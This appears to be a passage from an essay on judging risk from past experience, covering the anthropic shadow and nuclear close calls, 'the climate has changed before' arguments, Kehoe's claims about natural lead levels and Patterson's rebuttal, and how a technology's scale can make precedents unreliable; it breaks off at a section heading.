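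If a catastrophe had a 50 per cent chance of striking a planet (P) and people had a 10 per cent chance of surviving it (Q), it would strike about 500 of 1,000 planets, and people would survive on 50 of those. People would then be alive on 550 planets, and only 50 of these, about 9 per cent, would have a catastrophe in their record. Survivors who relied on the record would therefore underestimate the true 50 per cent risk by a factor of 5.5. This factor grows without limit as Q approaches zero.

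Tegmark and Bostrom (2005), in *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?*, had applied similar reasoning to events that could sterilise a planet. Life on Earth has lasted nearly 4 billion years, but if intelligent observers take that long to evolve, they will all find that their planet has survived, however common such events are. The paper therefore looked at when Earth formed. If such events were common, most observers would live on planets that formed early. Earth formed fairly late, which suggests that such events are rare.

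The philosopher Teruji Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, replies that people should reason from the evidence they have, even if they could not have had any other. The argument has three steps:

1. The long survival of life is evidence that potentially deadly events are rare.
2. Given that life survived, the true rate of such events is probably higher than the observed one.
3. These two effects cancel out, so the observed rate is a fair guide after all.

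Thomas thinks that believers in the shadow focus on the second step and neglect the first. Suppose there are 1,000 safe planets, where the chance of catastrophe is 10 per cent, and 1,000 dangerous ones, where it is 50 per cent. On both kinds, people survive 10 per cent of catastrophes. Then 900 safe planets and 500 dangerous ones have a clean record, so someone who finds a clean record has a 64 per cent chance of living on a safe planet. That chance would be the same if everybody survived every catastrophe.

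Someone who refuses to count their own survival as evidence will compare only the inhabited planets. Among those, 900 of the 910 safe planets and 500 of the 550 dangerous ones have a clean record. Those shares are so close that finding a clean record would raise this person's confidence that their planet is safe only from 50 per cent to 52.

A story by the philosopher John Leslie supports Thomas's view. Fifty marksmen fire at a prisoner, and all of them miss. The prisoner could not have lived to observe the other outcome, but still has good reason to suspect that the marksmen meant to miss.

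The dispute hardly matters for a limited nuclear war. If humanity had a 99 per cent chance of surviving one, the factor of 5.5 in the example would shrink to 1.005. A war that destroyed several cities would leave billions of people to remember it, as people remember Hiroshima, so its absence from the record means that it did not happen. The shadow could matter for a war that might kill everyone, but Ćirković and colleagues mainly had asteroids, volcanoes and exploding stars in mind.

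### Two close calls

A count of the years without nuclear war doesn't show how close some of them came to one. On 27 October 1962, at the height of the Cuban missile crisis, American warships found the Soviet submarine B-59 and dropped small practice charges to make it surface. The crew had been in extreme heat and had lost contact with Moscow. The Americans did not know that the submarine carried a torpedo with a nuclear warhead. It surfaced and later left the area without firing.

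What happened on board is less certain. Vadim Orlov, an intelligence officer on the submarine, said decades later that the captain, Valentin Savitsky, thought war might have begun and ordered his men to prepare the nuclear torpedo. In Orlov's account, a senior officer, Vasily Arkhipov, helped calm him. Other veterans of the Soviet submarine force have doubted that Savitsky gave such an order. Firm evidence does not support the story that Arkhipov alone saved the world by voting against a launch.

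The other case occurred on 26 September 1983, when Soviet satellites signalled that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer at the warning centre near Moscow, reported the warnings as a false alarm. He reasoned that a real attack would involve far more than five missiles, and he distrusted the new system. Ground radar later detected no missiles. Sunlight on high clouds had apparently triggered the warnings.

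Nobody seriously disputes that the false alarm happened, but people disagree about how close it came to causing a war. Petrov could not launch anything himself. Russia's mission to the United Nations said in 2006 that neither country would have considered a nuclear strike on the basis of a single warning system. That statement served Russia's interests, although some independent experts also think the Soviet leadership would have waited for confirmation. But relations were very bad that month, after a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner, and the leaders would have had only minutes to decide.

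Both incidents are a problem for Mueller's argument because his best evidence is about what national leaders wanted. Khrushchev's horror of war would not have helped if a frightened captain had fired first. Mueller does mention three Harvard analysts who, in the 1980s, found it hard to devise a plausible path to a major war even when they assumed accidents. But a peaceful outcome doesn't show that an incident was safe. If there had been ten close calls, each with a 5 per cent chance of leading to nuclear use, there would still have been about a 60 per cent chance that all ten ended peacefully.

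### What kept the weapons unused

Many people credit deterrence, in which each side held back because it expected the other to retaliate. This is plausible for the United States and the Soviet Union, although Mueller is right that the fear of another ordinary world war might have been enough. Deterrence explains less well why nuclear weapons weren't used in wars against countries that had none. The United States accepted a stalemate in Korea and defeat in Vietnam without using nuclear weapons. In 1982 Argentina invaded the Falkland Islands, a British territory, apparently without expecting Britain to respond with nuclear weapons.

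In *The Nuclear Taboo* (2007), the political scientist Nina Tannenwald argues that American leaders came to see nuclear weapons as unacceptable, and that this helped restrain them in Korea, Vietnam and the 1991 Gulf War. Some of her best evidence comes from people who disliked the taboo. In 1953, Eisenhower and Dulles agreed that they would somehow have to destroy it, and two years later they publicly compared small atomic weapons to ordinary arms.

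Mueller accepts that there is something like a nuclear taboo, but doubts that it changed much. He thinks commanders held back because they had no good targets. An American study during the Korean War found that US forces could seldom locate large masses of enemy troops in time. In 1991 General Colin Powell examined the nuclear options against Iraq and concluded that seriously damaging a single armoured division in the desert would take many small nuclear weapons.

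Both explanations could be true, and it would be easy to tell them apart only if a nuclear attack had offered a clear military advantage. Surveys give some reason to worry about that case. In 2017 Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino reported that nearly 60 per cent of Americans would approve of a nuclear strike on an Iranian city if it saved 20,000 American soldiers in an imagined war. Leaders may feel the taboo more strongly than the public, but it is probably not strong enough to rely on alone.

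Governments also worked to limit the weapons and the risk of their use. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a direct line between their capitals after the Cuban crisis. Kennedy had warned in 1960 that as many as twenty countries might have a nuclear capacity by 1964. Most countries later joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, in which those without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them. American pressure helped stop weapons programmes in South Korea and Taiwan. The world's stock of warheads fell from about 70,000 in the mid-1980s to about 12,000 today, partly through treaties.

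In his book, Mueller calls the effort to control nuclear weapons mostly "an exercise in irrelevance", because wars come from political conflicts and few countries wanted the bomb anyway. In his 2026 essay, however, he quotes with approval a New York Times editorial's claim that society can restrain a dangerous innovation "once it decides to". If the editorial is right about nuclear weapons, their history is a reason to decide to restrain other dangers too, and therefore to take warnings about them seriously.

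His earlier explanation isn't very reassuring about other dangers either. If nuclear war never came because no major power wanted one, its absence is little evidence that people can avoid the harms they cause while pursuing something they do want, such as cheap electricity. And if luck played a large part, nobody can count on being lucky again.

Arms control treaties have weakened. New START, which took effect in 2011, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed long-range warheads each. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026 with no successor in place. The rule of succession, which estimates the next year's risk from the number of years without nuclear war, still gave a slightly lower estimate in August 2026, when that number rose from 80 to 81.

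## Are climate change and pollution nothing new?

The Earth's climate has been changing for billions of years, and people often answer warnings about climate change by pointing to that record. In October 2022 the podcaster Joe Rogan said that "the ice age happened without us" and that the change was probably part of a constant cycle. *Automated Fact-Checking of Climate Change Claims with Large Language Models* (2024) lists his remark among claims that fact-checkers had found faulty.

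A blunter version is that the climate has changed naturally before, so the present change is natural. This resembles the argument from past harms, but its conclusion is about the cause of the change. If it were right, burning less coal and oil would do little to stop the warming.

### Taking the argument apart

Cook, Ellerton and Kinkead (2018), in *Deconstructing climate misinformation to identify reasoning errors*, set the argument out in steps:

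1. A previous change in climate was not the result of human activity.
2. The climate is changing now.

Conclusion: the present change is not the result of human activity.

Both premises are true, but they don't guarantee the conclusion, so the argument isn't deductively valid. Cook and his co-authors show this with a parallel argument: a previous swan died without any human involvement, and this swan is dying, so humans have nothing to do with it. This doesn't follow, because somebody may have shot this swan.

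The argument is valid if we add the unstated premise that whatever did not cause something in the past will not cause it in the future. This premise is false, because people died for thousands of years before there were cars, and cars now kill people.

The argument also uses "climate change" to mean both past changes, which were mostly slow, and the present one, which is fast. Cook and colleagues compare this to the old joke that nothing is better than eternal happiness, and a ham sandwich is better than nothing, so a ham sandwich is better than eternal happiness. They remove the double meaning by rewriting the premise about the present to say that the climate is changing much faster than natural processes can explain. It then follows that human activity is needed to explain the change, which is the opposite of the argument's original conclusion.

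They say their method lets people without expertise in climate science reject bad arguments. It works for the hidden premise, which anyone can see is false, but not for the double meaning, because only climate science can show that natural processes are too slow to explain the present change.

They applied the method to 42 common claims and found faulty reasoning in all of them. This result is less striking because the claims came from an online course about climate myths, whose teachers had already judged them to be wrong. *Identifying Flawed Reasoning in Contrarian Claims about Climate Change* (Flack, Cook and colleagues, 2026) uses a broader list, with real examples from think tanks and blogs. It finds a fallacy in every claim analysed, and reports that 91 per cent of the claims needed hidden assumptions. But a method that finds fault with every argument it examines also needs to be tested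 on good arguments, to show that it can tell them from bad ones.

### Is it fair to demand proof?

Cook and colleagues judge the argument by the standard of deduction because people who deny human-caused warming usually state their conclusions as definite, saying that human activity is not the cause rather than that it might not be. But Cook and colleagues also point out that people say "smoking causes cancer" when they mean that it very likely does. Claims by people who doubt human-caused warming should be read the same way, and Rogan included the word "probably" in his.

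The paper says that an argument that the present warming is probably natural does not refute human-caused warming. This seems to dismiss the argument too quickly. If the warming were 90 per cent likely to be natural, that would be a good reason not to spend trillions on cutting emissions, even though it would not disprove human-caused warming.

Peter Ellerton, who co-wrote the paper, accepts such reasoning in an article for The Conversation. His example is someone who has been sick after every chocolate-covered oyster they have eaten, has just eaten another, and expects to be sick again. He calls this "not a bad argument", although the conclusion isn't certain. The climate argument can take the same form: every earlier change was natural, so this one probably is too. That would be a sensible first guess for someone who knew nothing else.

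A first guess based on past cases has to give way to evidence about the present one. When researchers examined dead swans from the River Thames around 1980, they found that the largest single cause of death was lead poisoning, mostly from fishing weights the birds had swallowed. A vet who found a dying swan might reasonably have suspected disease first, since swans have always died of natural causes, but that history could not show what had killed these birds. Britain banned most lead weights in 1987.

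### How the present warming differs

Climate changes when something alters the balance between the energy the Earth absorbs from the sun and the energy it sends back into space. In the ice ages, slow cycles in the Earth's orbit and tilt triggered these changes by shifting how sunlight fell across the planet over tens of thousands of years. As ice melted, it uncovered darker ground that absorbed more sunlight, and the warming oceans released carbon dioxide, which trapped more heat.

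Those cycles can't explain the present warming. *The Myth of the 1970s Global Cooling Scientific Consensus* (Peterson, Connolley and Fleck, 2008) describes a 1976 paper that linked the cycles to past ice ages. It concluded that, without human influence, the trend over the next several thousand years would be towards more ice.

The present warming is also much faster. The table compares it with the end of the last ice age, using estimates from a 2013 report by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research. The current rate comes from *Indicators of Global Climate Change 2025* (Forster, Walsh and colleagues, 2026).

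| Period | Global warming per century |
|---|---:|
| End of the last ice age, on average | 0.03–0.08 °C |
| End of the last ice age, fastest periods | 0.1–0.15 °C |
| Human-caused warming, 2016–2025 | 2.7 °C |

The current rate of warming is about 18 to 27 times that of the fastest periods. This comparison is a little unfair because ocean mud and other natural records blur short bursts of warming, so a fast decade 15,000 years ago might not show up. A fairer comparison uses the 1.37 °C of human-caused warming since the late nineteenth century, or about 0.9 °C per century, which is still at least six times as fast as the fastest periods.

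Speed alone doesn't prove that people are responsible for a change in climate, so identifying the cause takes other evidence. During the last ice age, temperatures over Greenland naturally jumped by 8 °C or more within decades, and did so several times. Those jumps were regional, and shifts in ocean currents that move heat around the planet probably explain most of them.

The World Meteorological Organization's *Greenhouse gas levels once again reach record high* (2026) gives an average carbon dioxide concentration of 426.8 parts per million (ppm) for 2025, 53 per cent above the 1750 level. Air bubbles in Antarctic ice show that the concentration stayed between about 170 and 300 ppm for the 800,000 years before industrialization. At the end of the last ice age, it rose by about 80 ppm over some 7,000 years. At the latest pace of 2.8 ppm a year, reported in Xinhua's *Greenhouse gas levels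 reach record high in 2025* (2026), the same rise would take about 29 years.

We can tell where the extra carbon dioxide in the air comes from by comparing human emissions with the rise in concentration. Forster and colleagues give a projected figure for human emissions in 2025 of about 43 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide, enough to raise the concentration by about 5.5 ppm. It rose by only about half that, so the oceans and the land must have taken in more than they gave out, which means they can't be the source of the increase.

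The pattern of warming also points to greenhouse gases rather than the sun. A brighter sun would warm the whole atmosphere, whereas extra carbon dioxide warms the lower atmosphere and cools the upper atmosphere. Since the late 1970s, instruments have recorded warming below and cooling above. Ozone loss explains some of the cooling, but not the cooling at the highest levels. Satellites that measure sunlight have found no increase that could account for the warming.

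Combining such evidence, Forster and colleagues estimate that the world was 1.26 °C warmer in 2016–2025 than in the late nineteenth century, and that human activity caused 1.24 °C of this, with a likely range of 1.0 to 1.5 °C. The top of that range is higher than the observed warming because natural influences may have cooled the planet slightly.

### What the ice ages say about the future

Past climate changes are useful evidence of how strongly temperature responds to changes in the planet's energy balance. At the coldest point of the last ice age, the world was about 6 °C colder than in pre-industrial times. Large ice sheets reflected more sunlight, and the air held less greenhouse gas and more dust. Together, these differences reduced the energy reaching or staying near the surface by roughly 8 watts per square metre.

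- Response to each watt: 6 °C ÷ 8 = 0.75 °C
- Push from doubling carbon dioxide: about 4 watts per square metre
- Expected warming from a doubling: 4 × 0.75 °C = 3 °C

This calculation is rough because both ice-age figures are uncertain and a warm planet may not respond exactly as a cold one did. But the IPCC's best estimate in 2021, which drew on several other kinds of evidence, was also 3 °C, with a likely range of 2.5 to 4 °C.

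The calculation is a problem for anyone who argues both that the climate has always swung dramatically and that extra carbon dioxide will make little difference. If the climate barely responded to a push, the ice ages would have been much milder. A sceptic could reply that some unknown natural push made them so cold, which would mean a weaker response to each watt. But the sceptic would then have to identify that push and explain why it left no trace in the ice and mud that preserve evidence of the others.

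### People have always adapted

Some people accept that humans are warming the planet but expect to cope, because people have adapted to changes in climate before. There is a lot of truth in this. People lived through the last ice age and the sea level rise of about 120 metres that followed, and they have settled in both Siberia and the Sahara.

People have also become much better at surviving bad weather. In November 1970 a cyclone killed at least 300,000 people in what is now Bangladesh. In May 2020 Cyclone Amphan, one of the strongest storms ever recorded in the Bay of Bengal, killed fewer than 30 there, after the authorities had moved more than two million people to shelters. Worldwide, weather disasters killed more than 50,000 people a year in the 1970s and fewer than 20,000 a year in the 2010s, even though the number of recorded disasters rose. A forecast of deaths from climate change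 that leaves out this progress will probably be too high.

Bangladesh coped with cyclones by building shelters, improving its forecasts and training tens of thousands of volunteers to spread warnings, so its success is a good argument for preparing.

The older examples are less comforting. Humanity survived the rise in sea level after the ice age, but the water flooded Doggerland, an inhabited plain between Britain and Denmark, and the people who lived there lost their land. They could move because there were only a few million humans on Earth, with no cities to abandon and no borders to cross.

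Farming began only after the ice age ended, about 11,000 years ago, and the average global temperature has been fairly steady for most of the time since. There is no record of farming societies living through 3 °C of global warming, so nobody can cite a past success.

Adaptation also has physical limits. The body cools itself by sweating, which stops working when the air is both very hot and very humid. Wet-bulb temperature combines heat and humidity, and above about 35 °C on that scale even a healthy person resting in the shade would die within hours. Laboratory tests suggest that the body starts to overheat several degrees lower. Air conditioning can protect people who can afford it and stay indoors, but it doesn't help those who work outside, such as farm workers.

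### Did scientists once predict an ice age?

Other people reply that scientists have raised false alarms before. They say that scientists warned of a new ice age in the 1970s, so there is no reason to believe them about warming. They often also cite Paul Ehrlich's failed forecasts of famine.

The story has some basis. Average temperatures had been falling slightly since the 1940s, mostly in the Northern Hemisphere. In 1971 two scientists calculated that four times as much dust and haze in the air might be enough to trigger an ice age. In 1975 a Newsweek article called "The cooling world" warned of falling food production.

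To find out what scientists thought, Peterson and colleagues searched journals from 1965 to 1979 for papers about how the climate might change over the following decades or century:

| | Papers | Citations up to 1983 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Pointed to cooling | 7 | 325 |
| Neutral | 20 | 424 |
| Pointed to warming | 44 | 2,043 |

Some of these papers made no forecast. The survey counted a paper as pointing to warming even if it only estimated the effect of doubling carbon dioxide, and as pointing to cooling even if it only estimated the effect of dust and haze. The authors classified the papers themselves, and someone else might have classified a few differently. But even if all 20 neutral papers had pointed to cooling, the warming papers would still have been in the majority.

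The balance also shifted over time. Up to 1974, the list has 5 papers that pointed to cooling and 13 that pointed to warming. From 1975 to 1979, it has 2 for cooling and 31 for warming. The 1971 paper overestimated the cooling from haze and underestimated the warming from carbon dioxide, and one of the scientists who wrote it helped correct the mistake within a few years.

Some later accounts also cut their quotations short. In 2003 James Schlesinger, a former American energy secretary, quoted a 1972 report as saying the present warm period should be drawing to an end. He left out its estimate that the next ice age was about 20,000 years away. He also left out the following sentence, which said that human interference had possibly, or even likely, already put the climate on a different path.

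Even if scientists had wrongly agreed that the world would cool, that mistake would mainly have counted against later forecasts made by the same method. In 1979 a panel of the US National Research Council estimated that doubling carbon dioxide would warm the world by 1.5 to 4.5 °C, and the world has since warmed about as much as such estimates implied.

### How common are these claims?

*Computer-assisted classification of contrarian claims about climate change* (Coan, Boussalis and colleagues, 2021) examined arguments against climate science and policy in 255,449 documents published between 1998 and 2020 by 20 conservative think tanks and 33 blogs. Most of the claims attacked climate policies or the reliability of scientists and campaigners. The most common of the remaining claims was that natural cycles explain climate change.

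Rojas, Algra-Maschio and colleagues (2024) found in *Augmented CARDS* that blaming climate change on natural causes was also among the five most common arguments against climate science or policy on Twitter in late 2022. Experts labelled 2,607 tweets, and of the 1,558 that disputed climate science or policy, 154 (about 10 per cent) blamed natural causes. The sample had a far higher proportion of such tweets than Twitter as a whole, so the share is only a rough guide.

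Politicians in the US Congress use the claim less. Coan, Malla and colleagues (2026), in *Large language model reveals an increase in climate contrarian speech*, studied speeches from 1994 to 2024. More than a third of the contrarian claims were about the cost of climate policy, and claims about natural variability were much rarer. Members of Congress kept questioning the science but added many more arguments against acting on it.

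The American government's dispute over climate science in 2025 and 2026 followed a similar pattern. In July 2025 the Department of Energy published a report by five researchers whom the energy secretary had chosen. *A Critical Review of Impacts of Greenhouse Gas Emissions* (Christy, Curry and colleagues, 2025) accepted that carbon dioxide warms the planet. It argued that natural variability makes it hard to say how much of the change people have caused, and that the sun might have contributed more to recent warming than most scientists think. The department's own summary instead emphasized the claims that warming does less economic damage than people believe and that aggressive cuts in emissions could do more harm than good.

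The report came out as the Environmental Protection Agency was proposing to withdraw its 2009 finding that greenhouse gases endanger public health. Climate scientists called the report misleading, according to Science Feedback's *Misleading U.S. Department of Energy climate report chooses bias over science*. The agency withdrew the finding in February 2026, and many states and cities went to court. Menton (2026), in *D.C. Circuit Endangerment Finding Litigation*, defends the five researchers but quotes a motion in which their opponents allege that the agency relied on a draft of the report when it argued in its proposal that regulating vehicle emissions would be futile, then disclaimed that reliance in the final rule.

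President Trump used the "nothing new" argument more directly. In September 2025 he told the United Nations General Assembly that people had once said global cooling would kill the world, then said global warming would.

### Can people learn to spot the flaw?

Cook and colleagues hope that people who have been shown why an argument is bad will resist it later, much as a vaccine prepares the body for a disease. Experimental support for this idea is mixed.

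In 2017 Sander van der Linden and colleagues tested whether warnings could protect about 2,000 Americans from being misled by a petition presented as evidence that thousands of scientists reject human-caused warming. People who read only that 97 per cent of climate scientists agree on the cause raised their estimates of the agreement by about 20 percentage points. People who read this and then saw the petition ended up almost where they had started. A general warning about misleading tactics preserved a gain of about 6 points, and a detailed explanation of what was wrong with the petition preserved about 13.

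In another experiment that year, John Cook and two colleagues explained only the general trick of presenting unqualified people as experts, without mentioning the petition or the 97 per cent figure. The explanation still neutralised the petition's effect. Skeptical Science's *New Publication* reports that this kind of correction worked across the political spectrum.

In a larger test in 2023, with 6,816 participants in 12 countries, Tobia Spampatti and colleagues showed people a series of real misleading claims about climate. The claims lowered belief in climate change by 0.16 standard deviations, a small effect. The researchers tried six ways of protecting people beforehand, such as building trust in scientists, and found almost no benefit, with every effect below 0.20. None of the six taught people to recognise a particular fallacy, so the result doesn't show that such teaching fails. But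 it suggests that protection against one petition may not carry over to a stream of different claims.

Training can also make people more suspicious of news in general. A 2023 reanalysis of experiments with games that teach people to spot misinformation found that players mostly became more likely to call any news false, including true news. None of this research has settled whether teaching people about the dying swan would help them judge the argument about past climates.

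### Lead in everybody's blood

People who cite the ice ages are right that those were natural. In the case of leaded petrol, however, an expert measured the past wrongly and then compared the present with it.

American filling stations began selling petrol in 1923 with tetraethyl lead, an additive that stopped engines from knocking. In October 1924 five workers at a New Jersey refinery that was making the additive died of lead poisoning, some after hallucinating violently. The Surgeon General called a conference, and a committee of experts reported in 1926 that there were no good grounds for a ban, although it wanted more research. For the next four decades much of that research came from Robert Kehoe, a toxicologist in Cincinnati who was also the medical director of the Ethyl Corporation, which sold the additive.

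Kehoe's case had three steps:

1. Everybody has lead in their body, including people who live far from cars and factories.
2. The body gets rid of lead about as fast as it takes it in.
3. Lead poisoning appears only above a threshold, at about 80 micrograms in each decilitre (a tenth of a litre) of blood.

Conclusion: the lead in ordinary people is natural and harmless.

He had evidence for each step. In the early 1930s he found lead in the residents of a Mexican farming village with hardly any traffic. Volunteers who took in lead in his laboratory began to excrete more of it. He saw no obvious poisoning in workers below his threshold, and the safety rules he introduced made factories less deadly.

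But the villagers in Mexico ate from pottery with lead glazes. Kehoe had compared Americans exposed to lead pollution with Mexicans exposed to lead from another source, and mistook the lead found in both groups for a natural part of the human body.

Clair Patterson, a geochemist at the California Institute of Technology, came to study lead pollution by accident. In the 1950s he worked out the age of the Earth from the lead in meteorites. Lead from the air, the pipes and his own hair kept getting into his samples, so he had to build an exceptionally clean laboratory. He then found much more lead near the surface of the ocean than in deep water, which suggested that most of the surface lead had arrived recently.

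In his 1965 paper *Contaminated and Natural Lead Environments of Man*, he estimated that a typical American's body held about 200 milligrams of lead, compared with a natural level of about 2. He argued that Kehoe and others had mistaken typical lead levels for natural ones. Kehoe reviewed the paper for the journal and recommended publishing it, expecting readers to see its faults.

The paper had weak points. Patterson had no unpolluted people to examine, so he calculated the natural level from the amount of lead in rocks, soil and food. He also hadn't shown that ordinary levels did any harm, since a hundred times a tiny amount may still be safe. But if he was right, nobody could cite humanity's long experience with lead as proof of safety, because people had never lived with so much of it.

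Later measurements supported him:

| Measurement | Before heavy pollution | Later | Increase |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Lead in an adult's body (Patterson's 1965 estimates) | 2 mg | 200 mg | 100 times |
| Lead in a kilogram of Greenland ice or snow | under 0.001 µg (800 BC) | over 0.2 µg (1965) | over 200 times |
| Lead in a decilitre of blood | 0.016 µg (estimate) | about 15 µg (US, 1976) | about 900 times |

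Patterson and two colleagues published the Greenland figures in 1969. The steepest rise in lead came after 1940, as leaded petrol spread. In 1980 he and Dorothy Settle showed why other scientists had missed the problem. They found about 0.3 parts per billion of lead in fresh tuna, where a government laboratory had reported about 400. Lead from the laboratory had probably contaminated its samples, which made fresh tuna look almost as contaminated as tuna from cans sealed with lead.

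The removal of lead from petrol then showed that petrol had been a major source of the lead in Americans' blood. Between 1976 and 1980, the amount of lead that Americans burned in petrol fell by about half, and the average level in their blood fell by 37 per cent.

Evidence of harm came from children who seemed well. In 1979 Herbert Needleman reported that children with a lot of lead in their baby teeth scored about four points lower on intelligence tests than those with little. Critics objected to his statistics, and poverty might have explained both the higher lead and the lower scores. A 2005 study combined results for 1,333 children from seven groups and adjusted for differences in their families. As lead in the blood rose from 2.4 to 10 micrograms per decilitre, scores fell by about 3.9 points, and as it rose from 10 to 20 they fell by a further 1.9. Scores fell most steeply at the lowest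 levels, far below Kehoe's threshold of 80, and researchers have found no level that is clearly safe.

The United States banned leaded petrol for road vehicles in 1996, and in 2021 Algeria became the last country to stop selling it. The estimate of 0.016 micrograms for natural blood lead comes from a 1992 paper by Russell Flegal and Donald Smith, which reported that the lowest levels measured in people in remote parts of the world were 50 to 200 times as high. Kehoe therefore could not have found an unpolluted village, however far from traffic he looked.

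## What changes when a technology grows in scale?

People who call a new technology just a bigger, faster or cheaper version of an old one often describe it correctly. Whether that is reassuring depends on what else changes as the scale increases. For example, doubling a lorry's load may only slow the lorry down, or it may make the lorry too heavy for a bridge to support.

### Heaps, molecules and phones

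Historians usually credit the heap paradox to Eubulides, a Greek philosopher of the fourth century BC. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox* sets it out in steps:

1. One grain of wheat does not make a heap.
2. If one grain does not make a heap, neither do two.
3. If two grains do not make a heap, neither do three, and so on up to a million.

Conclusion: a million grains of wheat do not make a heap.

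The conclusion is false, although nobody can point to the grain that makes the difference. Philosophers still disagree about where the reasoning goes wrong. Someone makes the same mistake if they say that each new machine is only slightly more powerful than the last, so the latest can't differ much from the first. The philosopher Dorothy Edgington gives the example of a dieter who doesn't care about the difference one chocolate will make to their weight. The dieter could say the same about every chocolate in the box.

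The paradox also works backwards. If a million grains make a heap, so do 999,999, and so on down to a single grain. People who raise alarms can make this mistake too, by assuming that a trace of something must be dangerous because a large dose is deadly. Drinking too much water in a few hours can kill, but a glass is safe. So the paradox shows that a difference of degree can matter, but it doesn't show at what point it starts to matter.

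*More Is Different* (Anderson, 1972) compares three molecules that follow the same physical laws but behave differently. An ammonia molecule is a pyramid with one nitrogen atom above three hydrogen atoms. The nitrogen slips through to the other side about 30 billion times a second, turning the pyramid inside out. Hydrogen phosphide has the same shape but is twice as heavy, and it flips at a tenth of that rate. A sugar molecule, with about 40 atoms, never flips.

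Anderson concluded that someone who knows how a few particles behave often can't work out how a large number of them will behave. For 30 years, physicists had all the laws they needed to explain why some very cold materials carry electricity without resistance, but they couldn't explain it. Anderson doubted that physics offered a useful parallel to human societies, though, so his examples can't show that any particular technology will change as it grows. He ended with a conversation in which F. Scott Fitzgerald says the rich are different from us, and Ernest Hemingway answers that they have more money. Both can be right, since someone with enough money can live without working.

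American police may search an arrested person's pockets without a warrant. In *Riley v. California* (2014), the government argued before the US Supreme Court that looking through the person's phone was much the same. The Court, in a line Just Security quotes, compared this to saying that a ride on horseback is "materially indistinguishable from a flight to the moon".

The Court also reasoned that searching someone's pockets had usually been a small intrusion, because nobody could carry every letter and photograph they owned. A phone can hold years of messages, pictures and locations, which together reveal far more than any one of them alone. The Court decided that police generally need a warrant to search a phone.

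According to Brodie and colleagues, the scientists who built the atomic bomb wanted the public to see it as "a different kind of difference". That phrase is not much help until somebody explains the difference, as Brodie did with his comparisons to V-1s and fleets of 500 bombers. Growth can make a precedent unreliable in at least five ways.

### When a technology crosses a threshold

Suppose 100 people catch an infection and each passes it to 0.9 others on average. They infect 90 more people, who infect 81, and the outbreak dies out after about 1,000 cases. If each person infects 1.1 others instead, every round is larger than the last until people change their behaviour or enough of them have had the disease. A town could have many small outbreaks at the lower rate and learn little about what would happen at the higher one.

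Anyone who claims that a technology will cross a threshold should be able to say what the threshold is and roughly where it lies. For an infection, the threshold is one new case for each existing case.

In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller worried that an atomic explosion might cross a threshold of this kind. It would be hotter than anything before it on Earth, and he thought it might start a self-sustaining nuclear reaction in the air or the sea. For that to happen, the reaction would have to produce energy faster than the hot gas lost it. His colleagues calculated that it would not, and the first atomic test confirmed this in 1945.

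The philosopher Nick Bostrom tells this story in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) and compares it with a calculation that went wrong. Before a 1954 hydrogen bomb test at Bikini Atoll, scientists predicted an explosion equal to 6 million tons of TNT, and 8 million at most. The explosion was equal to 15 million tons, because both kinds of lithium in the bomb contributed and the scientists had assumed that only one would. Bostrom thinks we were lucky that the mistake was in this calculation and not the earlier one.

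### When harm outruns repair

Suppose a technology causes 50 problems a month, this rate doubles every year, and a team can repair 60 a month.

- Problems per month after t months: 50 × 2^(t/12)
- The rate reaches 60 a month when t = 12 × log₂(1.2), or about 3.2 months
- From then until the end of the second year, about 2,420 problems arrive
- The team repairs about 1,250 of them, leaving a backlog of about 1,170

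The team has time to spare for the first three months, so a manager might reasonably conclude that it can cope. The team can still fall behind later, even if the problems become no harder to repair.

But it is unfair to let the problems grow and not the repairs. The table shows what happens if the team also grows:

| Repair capacity, starting at 60 a month | Backlog after 1 year | After 2 years | After 4 years |
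|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Stays fixed | 160 | 1,170 | 10,100 |
| Grows by 50% a year | 20 | 420 | 5,800 |
| Doubles every year | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Fixed for a year, then triples every year | 160 | 580 | 0 |

An optimist is completely right if capacity doubles every year, because no backlog forms. If capacity grows by 50 per cent a year, the team keeps up for nearly eight months instead of three, then falls behind. In the last row, the team responds late but grows faster than the problems. Its backlog peaks at about 620 after 27 months and disappears soon after the third year. Whether that is good enough depends on what happens to people while they wait, since a long wait is annoying if the problem is a pothole but could be fatal if it is a faulty brake.

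To find out whether a technology causes harm faster than the harm is repaired, someone has to measure both rates. Carbon dioxide, for example, builds up in the atmosphere because people emit it faster than the oceans and land absorb it.

Thomas Malthus misjudged the race between population and food supply in 1798. He argued that population would double every 25 years if nothing checked it, while food production could at best rise by the same fixed amount in each of those periods. At those rates, two centuries would bring 256 times as many people but only nine times as much food. World population has since grown about eightfold, and food production has grown even faster, because farmers adopted fertiliser, machinery and better seeds. In 1968, Paul Ehrlich also underestimated how much farmers could increase production.

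### When mistakes become irreversible

In March 1905 a boiler exploded at a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, killing 58 people. Massachusetts passed a boiler safety law two years later, and American engineers soon published a national code. People have made many technologies safer by learning from accidents.

In *Existential Risks* (2002), Bostrom argued that trial and error can't work for disasters that would kill everyone or permanently ruin humanity's prospects, because "there is no opportunity to learn from errors." He added that our instincts and institutions developed through experience with hazards such as epidemics and car accidents, which have happened many times and always left survivors who could learn from them.

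Growth can make a mistake irreversible by spreading it before anyone notices. If a company tests a harmful drug on 100 people, doctors can stop the trial before anyone else takes it. But when a whole country takes the drug for ten years before the harm appears, withdrawing it can't undo the population's exposure.

Bostrom's statement is a little too strong, because small failures can teach people about large ones. Airlines track minor faults that hurt nobody, including some that could have caused a crash. This works only if the small failures have the same causes as the large one. It is therefore worth asking whether a small failure would reveal the problem, and whether people could still undo most of the harm when they discovered it.

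In the early 1970s biologists learned to combine genes from different organisms, and some experts feared that a modified organism might escape and spread catastrophically. Scientists paused some experiments, assessed the risks and then continued under stricter laboratory rules. No such disaster has happened in fifty years of these experiments in laboratories all over the world. Luck is not a convincing explanation for that record, although *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, points out that someone could still call it luck. But the record is weaker evidence about the safety of later and riskier work, such as attempts to make deadly flu viruses spread more easily between mammals.

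### The Collingridge dilemma

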